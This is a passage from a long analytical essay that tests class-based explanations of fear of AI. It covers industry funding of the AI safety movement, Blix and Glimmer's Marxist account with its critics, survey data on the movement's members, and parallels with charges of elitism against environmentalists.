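Most of this spending does little to explain how fear of AI spreads. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks' super PACs and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. An advertisement that calls a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior" doesn't make viewers afraid of superintelligence. The money for public education is better evidence for the critics, because Anthropic described its donation as a way to "raise the salience" of AI policy, which means making people care more about it. But the first payment came in February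 2026, and by then Pew Research Center surveys had found for more than two years that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

Critics also tend to apply the word "capture" to only one camp. A light national law that cancels stricter state laws would also be capture if the firms it governs had shaped it. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that super PACs linked to OpenAI and Andreessen's firm are spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Large companies can also benefit from fewer rules, and in 2026 most of the industry's largest known donors spent money in support of fewer rules.

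### Who pays for the AI safety movement

The movement's research groups and campaigners existed before any of this and depended on technology money from early on. Their largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds many smaller grants. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute crypto tokens then worth several hundred million dollars. Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund gave generously in 2022 until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in fraud. Andreessen cited "wealthy donors" like Bankman-Fried as a sign of what he calls the AI risk cult.

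Some of these donors also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested. Bankman-Fried led the next round. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That could be a very large sum after the company's stock market listing, and any of it that went to safety groups would tie them more closely to Anthropic.

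These ties are a good reason to ask for disclosure, but they do not show that the donors are serving their class. A fortune explains why a person can fund a cause, but not why they chose that cause. Andreessen has sat on the board of Facebook, now Meta, since 2008, and Moskovitz helped found the company. They became the best-known funders of opposite sides of this dispute, so their shared economic position cannot explain the difference between them.

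Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, gave millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Meta, the source of most of Moskovitz's wealth, opposed that bill. A donor who wanted to protect the interests of technology owners, or even the value of his own shares, would not have supported that group.

A subtler and more plausible kind of class influence comes from funders, who decide which concerns people are paid to work on. A foundation may fund ten years of research on how to control a powerful AI system and very little on who should own it, without anyone ordering that outcome. Marx and Engels's point about the means of mental production applies here, since people with unpopular proposals and no grant have to work on them in their spare time. If this happens, the movement would probably favour remedies such as testing, licensing and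 treaties over public ownership or control by workers. That would help explain which solutions the movement proposes, but not why its members think AI is dangerous, because funders who think the danger is imaginary also have plenty of money.

### The movement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories six days later, according to *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The offering raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

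Many of the signatories lead the organisations that warn most loudly about catastrophe. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the heads of PauseAI's global and American groups, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Sacks made the same complaint the year before, but they want far stricter rules than he does.

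The movement's leaders issued a statement attacking the company that talks most about risk just before the largest share sale in history. This is strong evidence against the theory that the movement is simply a front for that company. It is weaker evidence about the movement as a whole, since many people who hold the catastrophic-risk view work at Anthropic or give to Public First.

The coalition was also much wider than the movement. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, counts among the signatories Thomas Wolf of the open-model company Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who argues online for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic of the movement, also signed. They agree about Anthropic but about almost nothing else to do with AI. Several signatories have business reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder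 of Musk's company xAI, now runs another AI company, Joseph Jacks invests in open-source firms, and Hendrycks has advised xAI for a token salary of one dollar. If Anthropic's stake is a reason to discount its warnings, these interests are equally a reason to discount the signatories' criticism.

### One class or a few firms

The record does not fit the broad version of the capture argument, in which technology capital as a whole spreads fear of AI to win protective rules. Investors in smaller rivals resisted strict laws, as that version predicts, but so did OpenAI, Google and Meta when one was close to becoming law in 2024. In 2026, owners spent tens of millions of dollars against each other, so they were not pursuing a common class interest in AI regulation.

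A narrower version of the argument, about particular firms and rules, is still plausible. Anthropic has spent $40 million on shaping the debate, and some of what it asks for would hurt competitors more than itself. In a July 2026 statement, it called for tighter controls on chip exports and for measures against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Both would mainly burden Chinese developers. They may also be good policy, but they have clear commercial value to Anthropic. In the same statement, Anthropic asked governments to take the power to slow or block the release of dangerous models. It has a lot to lose from such a power because it makes its money by selling its newest models, but it risks little by asking until a legislature writes the power into a bill. If Anthropic still supports the bill when its own next release is at stake, the capture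 argument will be much harder to make against it.

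## The argument that fear of AI is professional-class anxiety

The interests of owners cannot explain why people who own no part of an AI company worry about AI, so some critics on the left look to those people's jobs. These critics argue that professionals fear AI because it threatens the skills that give them their standing, and that professionals imagine this loss as the end of the world.

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer make the fullest case that fear of AI is professional-class anxiety in *Why We Fear AI*, a short Marxist book about why stories of AI catastrophe grip people. They mostly assume that a machine uprising is not a real prospect. Blix is a cognitive scientist in New York and Glimmer works on machine learning for a company in Germany, so both belong to the class whose fears they want to explain.

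### Ted Chiang's remark

The argument's premise comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was asked on Klein's podcast in 2021 whether people should fear a superintelligent AI that copies itself, and he replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". The longer transcript in kottke.org's *Ted Chiang* shows that he had layoffs in mind. He argued that when a company adopts a technology to cut costs and people lose their jobs, they blame the technology when they ought to blame the company's reasons for using it.

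Chiang then asked how much anyone would fear a new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care, free college and perhaps a basic income. He guessed that people would worry much less. Unlike most writing of this kind, his remark can be tested. If he is right, people in countries with generous welfare states should fear AI less than Americans with similar jobs and schooling.

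The test is most interesting for fear of extinction, because welfare benefits such as free child care would not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence. A Dane who takes that danger seriously has as much reason to be afraid as an American. If fear of extinction were nevertheless lower wherever fear of unemployment was lower, that would be good evidence that people were expressing an economic fear as a fear of extinction.

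Chiang separately questioned the danger itself. In a New Yorker essay from the same period, he wrote that the idea of AI programs designing ever better versions of themselves seemed less plausible the more closely he examined its assumptions.

### A will that belongs to nobody

In their first chapter, *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, Blix and Glimmer try to explain why a fear of layoffs would turn into a fear of a machine with a mind of its own, which Chiang's remark does not explain. In their account, an oil well can extract oil when considered as a tool, but must extract it when considered as capital, meaning an asset that has to earn a profit. In the Convergence interview *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, Blix gives the example of an ExxonMobil chief executive who reads about climate change and decides to stop drilling. The share price falls, the shareholders vote him out, and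 his successor drills. The company would still behave as if it wanted the oil, even if anyone in it were replaced.

The cultural critic Mark Fisher argued that people find it almost impossible to think of capitalism as having nobody in charge. Blix and Glimmer combine this with a point from the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, that readers cannot help imagining a mind behind a language model's fluent text even when they know there is none. Because AI is expensive capital that produces fluent text, Blix and Glimmer suspect that people imagine a speaker behind it and attribute to that speaker the drive for profit, the only kind of will they have ever encountered in a machine.

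Their main example is a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI told to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into them. They argue that if "profit" replaces "paper clips", the story describes how companies already treat the planet. In their view, people who tell it blame superintelligence when they should blame capital.

Oil companies do resemble the AI in the paper clip story, but the resemblance can also support fear of AI. The story is usually meant to show that a very capable system pursuing almost any goal without limit will take things that people need. An oil industry that cannot stop warming the planet is a good example. A reader could accept everything Blix and Glimmer write about oil companies and conclude that building more powerful goal-driven systems would be reckless, especially if companies like these are going to build them.

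### The same story in different classes

In Blix and Glimmer's reading, the story of a machine takeover is, for workers, about alienation, Marx's term for the way the things people make come back to them as a foreign power. Amazon uses software that watches warehouse workers on video and scores how quickly and correctly they store goods. A worker there used to have a supervisor, kind or unkind. Now a program produces the score that helps decide whether she keeps her job. Blix grants that the score still goes to a manager and that the program serves only Amazon's interests. Even so, a film about machines taking over is close to what she goes through on every shift.

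For owners, the story is about a revolt by the labour they control. This reading is older than the book. Boing Boing's *Why does Elon Musk think that AI is going to kill us* (2018) points out that ever since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the first robot story, such stories have shown exhausted robot workers rising up to destroy masters who live in luxury. But the revolt reading fits only the owners who are afraid. Andreessen employs people and has a great deal to lose in a revolution, yet he mocks the fear. An owner might also see a robot as a worker who will never strike. The reading would be more convincing if employers who had faced strikes or union drives feared AI more than employers who hadn't.

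Blix and Glimmer explain professionals' fear of AI as a fear of losing rank. Because they give every class its own reason to be afraid, a survey would not count against them whether it found equal fear in all classes or large gaps between them. Evidence about people's reasons could count against them. For instance, warehouse workers scored by software should find takeover stories more believable than workers on the same pay with a human supervisor. If they don't, the alienation reading loses its best example.

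### Why professionals would fear for their rank

The argument is roughly that managers and experts use their intelligence to justify earning more than other people and giving them orders. In a passage that Villarreal (2025) quotes at length in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, Blix and Glimmer call intelligence the "post-hoc justification of social hierarchy", meaning that the rank came first and the reason for it later. AI undermines that justification, on this argument, because it does some of the higher-ranked work more easily than the lower-ranked work. If software can make the judgments, the ability to make them no longer explains why professionals rank above other people.

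Blix and Glimmer again use the Amazon warehouse as evidence. Watching workers ranks above stowing, the job of putting goods on shelves, but Amazon automated much of the watching while people still did the stowing. Blix and Glimmer think this is because stowing is harder. It requires knowing the same rules as checking whether an item is in the right place, and also fitting objects of every shape into a crowded bin. They add that the surveillance program, not a stowing robot, reminds people of Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. People high in the hierarchy, they write, find the thought of being treated like those at the bottom "as scary as the thought of death".

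The economic side of the argument comes from Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) described how employers move skill out of workers and into machines. Blix's example is the machinist who could cut complicated metal parts precisely. A computer-controlled machine now works out the cutter's path from a digital model. The machinist may know as much as ever but can no longer ask for a specialist's wage, and Blix calls this loss of bargaining power deskilling. Employers have no reason to treat deskilling differently from an increase in productivity. If a part takes an hour to make at $30 an hour, the employer can halve the labour cost by halving the time or by hiring someone at $15 an hour.

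Blix suggests that one way to understand the middle class is as people who earn extra because their work, such as designing machines, helps to deskill others. The engineers in the Ehrenreichs' account of the professional-managerial class (PMC) do this. Language models are now deskilling writers, programmers and designers as the computer-controlled cutter deskilled machinists, and this includes people whose own work used to deskill others. In a passage quoted by A Working Library, a blog of reading notes, Blix and Glimmer apply this idea to the "10x engineer", a mythical programmer worth ten ordinary ones. They argue that the extra value is the wages that the company no longer pays the other nine.

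Professionals are certainly anxious about AI. *For White-Collar Workers, AI Also Stands for “Apocalyptic Insecurity”*, in The New Republic, describes Jade, who works in insurance technology and suspects that she is building the system that will replace her, and Lexi, a 56-year-old copywriter living on her savings after thirty years in the trade. The article also describes Claire, a data scientist who in three months went from writing code to overseeing AI agents that write it. She misses the work itself, and said, "I’m afraid of losing my dreams to AI." This is a loss of craft and standing as well as money, much as Blix and Glimmer describe.

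But the workers in the article talk about their jobs, and none of them mentions extinction. People who can say openly that AI may take their work have little reason to express that fear indirectly. This is only weak evidence, because the reporters were writing about job insecurity and chose people to interview accordingly. Still, it shows a gap in the argument. Blix and Glimmer give good reasons to expect professionals to fear AI, but very little reason to expect that fear to be about human extinction.

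One problem with the stowing example is that it depends on what robots can do at a given moment, and a journalist interviewed in Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* describes a brand new Amazon warehouse that is "becoming highly automated with robots". If robots learn to stow as well as software monitors workers, professionals will no longer be especially at risk. The supervisor whom Amazon's software displaced was also a low-level manager, whereas the people who publish warnings about extinction are more often researchers. The warehouse example doesn't show that their rank was at risk when they began to worry.

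Dario Amodei is harder to place. He called himself one of the people who benefit most from AI, but told an interviewer that there was "still something a bit threatening" about the systems he builds, as Fortune (2026) reported. His income is safe, so if his unease comes from his class position, it must be about the standing of human intellect rather than money. It could equally come from the dangers he has publicly described for years, and a single remark is not enough to tell which.

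The same article describes an idea from the labour economist David Autor that suggests a better test. Autor thinks that AI, if people manage it well, could let many more workers make the kinds of decisions that doctors, lawyers, programmers and teachers now keep to themselves. Professionals would lose some of their exclusivity, and other people's pay would rise. If fear of AI is really fear of losing status, workers who stand to move up should welcome this prospect.

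The professional-class argument would be weaker if people with no professional status to lose feared extinction from AI as much as professionals do. It would also be weaker if professionals who expect AI to take over their work feared extinction no more than colleagues in the same field who expect to keep theirs.

### Villarreal's reply

Nicolas Villarreal reviewed Blix and Glimmer's book for Cosmonaut, a Marxist magazine. He agrees that companies use AI to watch and discipline workers, and thinks the book could have gone further on that subject. But he finds its explanation of the fear of AI "a bit too neat".

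First, he doubts that surveillance software scares people more than robots do. He points to the comments under any Boston Dynamics video of a robot running or jumping. In his view, people fear general capability, meaning abilities that anyone could use for any purpose, and a more dexterous robot frightens them more. He adds that Blix and Glimmer briefly trace fear of robots to fear of a lower-class uprising, which supports his view. A ruling class fears its workers because human beings can do almost anything, including overthrow or replace it.

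YouTube comments are weak evidence, and so is Blix and Glimmer's appeal to what reminds "us" of Skynet. The Skynet example is ambiguous too, because in the films Skynet is a military control system that also sends out armed robots. Researchers could settle the matter fairly cheaply by showing one group of people the warehouse scoring software and another group an agile robot, then asking both groups how much AI frightens them. Blix and Glimmer's argument implies that managers and professionals would find the software more disturbing. If people in every occupation found the robot more frightening, Villarreal would be right.

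Villarreal's most important complaint is that Blix and Glimmer never seriously engage with the arguments for AI risk. People who warn about runaway AI have detailed arguments and, as he puts it, a whole library of essays and videos. The omission weakens Blix and Glimmer's explanation, because people often believe something after finding an argument for it convincing. If most people came to fear AI that way, class position explains much less, though it might still explain who came across the argument and had time to read it. Researchers could test this by giving the same case for AI risk to people in different occupations and comparing how many change their minds.

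Villarreal also disputes the history. He writes that the ideology began almost twenty years ago among "outcast and socially isolated teenagers" who were interested in science and engineering and met on forums such as LessWrong, not among ambitious Silicon Valley professionals. This is a weaker objection to the class explanation than it seems, because such teenagers may well have been the children of engineers and already felt the pressure on professionals' children that the Ehrenreichs described. Villarreal gives no evidence about the movement's make-up, which is needed to settle the question.

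The dates he mentions are more damaging to the argument. Blix and Glimmer's mechanism needs AI to threaten professional work, and in the late 2000s no program could write a decent essay or do a programmer's job. General status anxiety could still have played a part, but anxiety about software taking over experts' judgement can't explain why anyone feared superintelligence before software could do that. It could at most explain why so many more people were ready to listen after 2022.

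### Fear among people whom AI doesn't yet hurt

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, had already linked fear of AI to privilege in a June 2016 essay for the New York Times. She argued that affluent white men worry about a future superintelligence because the harms AI already causes do not affect them. Four months later, Crawford and Ryan Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. That article belongs with the distraction argument because it is about the effect of the fear, whereas the newspaper essay is about who has it and why.

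Crawford explains a well-paid engineer's fear of superintelligence in almost the opposite way from Blix and Glimmer. She argues that he fears it because he is secure. Police software has never flagged him and no hiring program has rejected him, so the only AI danger he can imagine for himself is one that would kill everybody. Blix and Glimmer argue that he fears it because he is insecure and can see his own skills being built into a machine.

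The two explanations can now be tested against each other, because since 2016 AI has begun to affect the work of the people Crawford had in mind. If she was right, programmers and writers who now feel harm from AI in their own lives should be turning from the distant danger to the present one, whereas if Blix and Glimmer are right, they should be growing more afraid of catastrophe. A survey that followed one group of professionals over several years could show which of these happened, if either. Finding neither would count against both explanations.

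Crawford's argument would also fail if people subject to AI systems, such as tenants screened by software or workers scheduled by it, feared catastrophe as much as affluent white men do. Counting the men among those who worry is not enough to support her, because AI research has been mostly male and well paid. The proper comparison is with AI researchers who don't worry and with the many rich men who fund campaigns against the warnings.

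### Fong and the future of unions

Benjamin Fong (2026) makes a related accusation, that writers in the labour movement mistake a problem of white-collar workers for a problem of all workers. His article, *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism*, published in the left-wing Damage Magazine in March, criticises the labour journalist Hamilton Nolan. Nolan had written that AI is shrinking the part of the economy where unions can help people, and that this part will eventually become "too small to matter to most humans". Fong notes that the people Nolan names are nearly all professionals, among them writers, architects, lawyers, scientists and teachers.

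Fong responds by calculating what would happen if AI destroyed 30 per cent of professional and related jobs today, a figure he takes from the range of business analysts' forecasts for the next decade. This official occupational category, which includes most of Nolan's examples, accounted for 25.7 per cent of American wage and salary workers in 2025, and 14.7 per cent of the workers in it belonged to unions. The table shows what would happen to 100 typical workers in his scenario.

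| Out of 100 workers today | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In professional jobs | 25.7 | 18.0 |
| Professionals in unions | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| All union members | 10.0 | 8.9 |

Across the whole workforce, that is a loss of 1.65 million union members. Fong concludes that union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, would fall from 10 to 8.9 per cent. This assumes that every displaced professional finds another job and that none of the new jobs is unionised. If the lost jobs are not replaced, about 92 of every 100 workers remain and density is 9.6 per cent. Even if AI eliminated every professional job, about 74 of every 100 workers would remain, about 6 of them union members, for a density of 8.4 per cent. Fong is therefore right that losing the occupations on Nolan's list would not end unions.

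However, the calculation depends on which occupations are on the list. Office clerks, sales staff and managers fall outside the professional category, but AI may take over much of their work too. Fong also assumes that union members lose their jobs at the same rate as other professionals, which may overstate the loss if schoolteachers, who are often in unions, are hard to replace. Almost two in five American union members are professionals by his own figures, which is too large a share for organised labour to treat their problems as someone else's.

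Manual workers have fought automation too. Blix and Glimmer mention that the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike in 2024 and demanded limits on automation, a year after actors' and screenwriters' unions won contract terms on AI. If Fong's diagnosis is right, such demands should come mainly from white-collar unions, and dockworkers and drivers should care much less. A series of strikes over AI in warehouses, ports and trucking would be evidence against his diagnosis.

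Fong and Nolan are also not arguing about extinction. Fong uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that AI will make most workers, and therefore unions, irrelevant. Someone can believe this without thinking AI will kill anybody, or expect an AI catastrophe and still think unions will do well until it happens. Fong's essay is good evidence that white-collar writers generalise from their own trades when they write about jobs, but it gives no direct reason to think that fear of extinction comes from the same habit.

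Blix agrees with Fong that AI threatens professionals in particular, but draws nearly the opposite political lesson. He told Convergence that capitalism is now undermining people it used to favour, and that the left has a chance to recruit them before the right does. Lawyers, doctors and teachers might not care about socialism, he said, but they care about the quality of their work, and their professional associations could become places to organise. The New Republic's reporters similarly hope for an alliance of office and manual workers like the one that formed during the New Deal. Fong would rather unions did not adopt the professionals' fear. Who is right depends partly on whether manual workers already share that fear.

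## Who makes up the AI safety movement

Fear of losing professional rank can explain the AI safety movement only if its members have that rank or grew up expecting it. Villarreal doubted that this was true of the early members, who he thinks were mostly isolated teenagers on internet forums, but he gave no figures. Figures exist for later years because the communities from which the movement recruits often survey their members.

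### What the community surveys found

Nobody keeps a list of everyone who works or campaigns on AI safety. The closest proxy for this group is the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible through quantitative reasoning and steered a lot of money and talent into early AI safety research. But many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare instead, and many people who worry about AI have no connection to effective altruism.

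Effective altruists have answered much the same survey every year or two since 2014. Of the 2,078 respondents in 2024, 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and 10 per cent were Asian. The median age was 31. About 70 per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and under 5 per cent on the right. Gender and race figures were similar in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, in which 71 per cent of 2,166 respondents were men and 76 per cent were white.

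In 2019, more than 90 per cent of survey respondents had a degree or were studying for one, while most American adults don't have a bachelor's degree. In 2024, of the 1,652 people who named a university, almost 30 per cent had attended one of the top 25 in the world and almost 80 per cent one of the top 200. Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard came up most often. That partly reflects where effective altruists have recruited, and the survey probably undercounts strong universities in non-English-speaking countries.

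In 2024, 57 per cent of respondents worked full time and 23 per cent were students. Research was the most common main strategy for doing good through a career (18.5 per cent), followed by "earning to give" (15 per cent), which means taking a job to donate much of the pay. In 2020, respondents who had finished studying were spread fairly evenly across companies, non-profits, government, and think tanks or advocacy groups. These categories are broad, but together with the degrees they suggest that members come overwhelmingly from the professional-managerial class.

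Income is less certain because the survey hasn't covered it since 2020. A member of the survey team wrote that incomes in earlier rounds were surprisingly low, probably because so many respondents were students or had just started work. The team member also thought that effective altruists came from strikingly privileged backgrounds, and respondents reported few money or job troubles in childhood when asked in 2020. Low pay after a comfortable childhood is roughly what Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich would expect of young people who have to earn their parents' class standing again, but it is also typical of almost any group of recent graduates from good universities.

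According to *EA Survey 2024*, respondents tend to be more racially diverse in places where the general population is more diverse, though differences in income and education may also matter.

The survey team suspects that less committed members are less likely to answer, and nobody knows the true make-up of the community. The number of people who answered the question on gender fell by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Among those the team could track, people on the right and centre-right were somewhat less likely to answer again than people on the left, although the right-leaning group started with only 79 people. The survey also misses AI safety workers who would not call themselves effective altruists, such as many academics and protest organisers.

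Other surveys come closer to the subject of AI but cover class less well. Much of the early writing on AI risk appeared on the forum LessWrong. About half of the 552 users who gave their age in one of its censuses were under 30. Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has many of the same readers, and its *ACX Survey Results 2025* drew 5,975 respondents. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* puts their average age at 37.6, against 50.0 for the American public. It is an amateur comparison whose author wrote the code largely with AI and advised readers to be suspicious of it. Many of the blog's readers also have no part in the movement.

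Surveys of people who do the work are much smaller. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers agreed to share their answers to a survey before an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 per cent. The survey covered their beliefs and priorities but not their backgrounds. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people who already agreed with them, and guessed that the circle accounted for about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject.

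| Group surveyed | Answers | Main weakness as a picture of the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | Includes people who work on other causes, misses safety workers outside effective altruism |
| LessWrong users | 552 (age question) | Misses people who don't use the forum |
| Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | 5,975 | Includes many people who take no part in AI safety |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 | Misses campaigners and policy staff |
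| Leaders at the 2026 summit | 59 | Misses anyone the organisers did not invite |

Members of the movement are probably mostly young, male, white and very well educated. It is much less clear how they differ from educated people who think AI is safe, and a class explanation depends on that comparison.

### Two lists of names

Public statements also show who belongs to the movement, or at least whom it wants the public to see. Of the first hundred people listed under the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), 52 gave a post at a university or research institute and 34 gave a company. Most of the other 14 were politicians, former officials or heads of policy groups. Three of the movement's funders, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin, also signed.

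In the Ehrenreichs' terms, the signatories came from the professional-managerial class and the ruling class. None of the first hundred gave a working-class job. But the organisers sought experts and public figures to show how many of them took the danger seriously. Professors and laboratory heads would also sign a letter about a dangerous virus. The list is therefore weak evidence of who is afraid of AI, though it is good evidence of who has authority on the subject.

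The Future of Life Institute organised a much stronger statement in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, as part of an attempt to reach President Trump's supporters. Other signatories included Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

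*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the organiser's own account, also lists the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti, as signatories. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that before the call it had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds". He had written to the chief executives of the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. None of the laboratory heads who signed in 2023 is among the names the organisers publicised.

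The second list covered a much wider range of politics, religions and occupations, but hardly a wider range of classes. Its signatories included a duke, a retired admiral, a billionaire and several actors, who are no closer to the working class than a professor of computer science is. Some also signed for different reasons. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates people, grooms children and sells advertising. The statement's preamble lists economic obsolescence and lost freedoms before extinction, so signing it doesn't prove that someone holds the catastrophic-risk view.

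Members of the public could also sign, and the Future of Life Institute has counted 134,015 signatures. If the organisers had asked signers for their occupations, the answers would be among the most useful evidence in the dispute. Celebrities' names are easier to publicise but are no substitute for that data.

### The complaint from inside

People who sympathise with the movement have complained about its make-up too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argues that the movement can't win without ordinary people. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white", with signs that few passers-by would have understood.

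According to the article, the movement deliberately kept the public out. Early members believed that a small group of very clever people could solve the problem with money and computing power, and that publicity might start a race to build the technology. Their worry about publicity had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, insularity was among the most common answers.

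Recruitment could explain most of the survey figures without any appeal to status anxiety, which is a problem for the class critic. If members recruited at Oxford and Harvard and did their political work in private meetings, the movement would consist mostly of graduates whether or not graduates had any special reason to fear AI.

According to the article, the movement is missing graduates from families without degrees who can't find work, women whom men have humiliated with fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that such people will fight hardest because AI has already hurt them. McCoy expects the big protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and thinks extinction could reach the political agenda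 through these issues.

John Sherman's case shows how awkward bringing in outsiders can be. Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until 2023, when he read a prediction that it would kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety hired him to direct its public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. The center had good reason to let him go, but he was also the kind of outsider the article recommends bringing in.

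The commentator Anton Leicht rejects the plan. He thinks the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and a vague public preference for regulation, and that a popular movement could damage both. He also expects that extinction would be the first concern dropped by a coalition that took on every grievance about AI. Sherman answers that the movement's present approach isn't working. Both could be right, in which case the movement would have to choose between influence and its original purpose.

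Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who did as much as anyone to spread the fear of extinction from AI, have already begun appealing to the general public. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders, whose politics centres on resisting billionaires. If they succeed in drawing in the public, the movement's membership in a few years should look less like the one found in surveys. If organisers now recruit everywhere and still only graduates join, recruitment will be a much weaker explanation of the movement's makeup and class a stronger one.

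### Environmentalists and the leisure class

Environmentalists faced nearly the same accusation in 1977, when the journalist William Tucker published a Harper's cover story called "Environmentalism and the Leisure Class" after a blackout in New York City. He looked back on it in an American Spectator article with the same title, written just after President Obama rejected the Keystone XL oil pipeline. The Harper's story was about Storm King Mountain, where the utility Con Edison had spent 15 years trying to build a plant that would pump water uphill at night and release it by day to make electricity. Residents of the Hudson Highlands stopped the plant, and many founders of their committee were descendants of the robber barons who had laid out estates there.

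Tucker took his explanation from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought that a leisure class sheltered from economic pressure would be the last to accept change. Tucker argued that people who are already comfortable lose little when progress stops. He repeated a Forest Service joke that an environmentalist is someone who built a mountain cabin last year, and a developer is someone who wants to build one this year. The same argument could apply to a well-paid AI researcher who wants to slow down a technology that might make expert advice cheap for everyone else.

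Readers objected that ordinary people worried about the environment too. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, National Public Radio asked Tucker about the farmers who feared radiation. He replied that everyone cares about nature, but only the truly affluent can care about it to the exclusion of everything else. This changed his claim from whether people worry about nature to how much they prioritize it and what they would give up for it. The distinction is reasonable, but it meant that no survey of ordinary concern could count against him.

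Tucker expanded the argument into a 1982 book, *Progress and Privilege*, which a Kirkus reviewer called the strongest radical critique of environmentalism around. In a rebuttal of the same title, Bennetta (1984) examined 23 reviews of the book and complained that most daily newspapers had given it to laymen who couldn't recognise its mistakes.

In 1986 the sociologists Denton Morrison and Riley Dunlap divided the accusation of elitism into three charges. *Compositional elitism* means that the members come from privileged groups. *Ideological elitism* means that their reforms are a cover for benefiting themselves or passing costs to others. *Impact elitism* means that the reforms hurt the poor, whatever anyone intended. Any one of these can be true of a movement without the other two. Rich members, for example, may campaign for something that mainly helps the poor.

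Morrison and Dunlap found the compositional charge exaggerated because environmentalists typically had above-average status, as most political activists do, but few belonged to the upper class. They thought the ideological charge might hold in some cases but saw little evidence that environmentalists consistently pursued their own interests. They took the impact charge most seriously because environmental reforms had tended to cost poorer people proportionately more. But they expected measures against workplace pollution and toxic waste to do the opposite, since those problems mostly harm the poor.

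The wider public differed from the activists. In *The Social Bases of Environmental Concern*, Van Liere and Dunlap (1980) reviewed 21 American studies to see how strongly environmental concern was linked to people's characteristics. They mostly compared correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Most of the correlations with education fell between 0.15 and 0.4, a weak to moderate link. Income had no consistent link to concern, and in some studies richer people were slightly less concerned. Occupational prestige mattered little. Even nearly all the usual characteristics combined, including age and politics, typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in concern.

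Van Liere and Dunlap also reported that critics of the class theory had argued it relied too heavily on studies of people who joined environmental organisations, who might not resemble the public. Working-class people often lived and worked in the most polluted places, so they had good reason to worry. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, since the people who write about extinction on forums are a tiny and unusual part of those uneasy about the technology.

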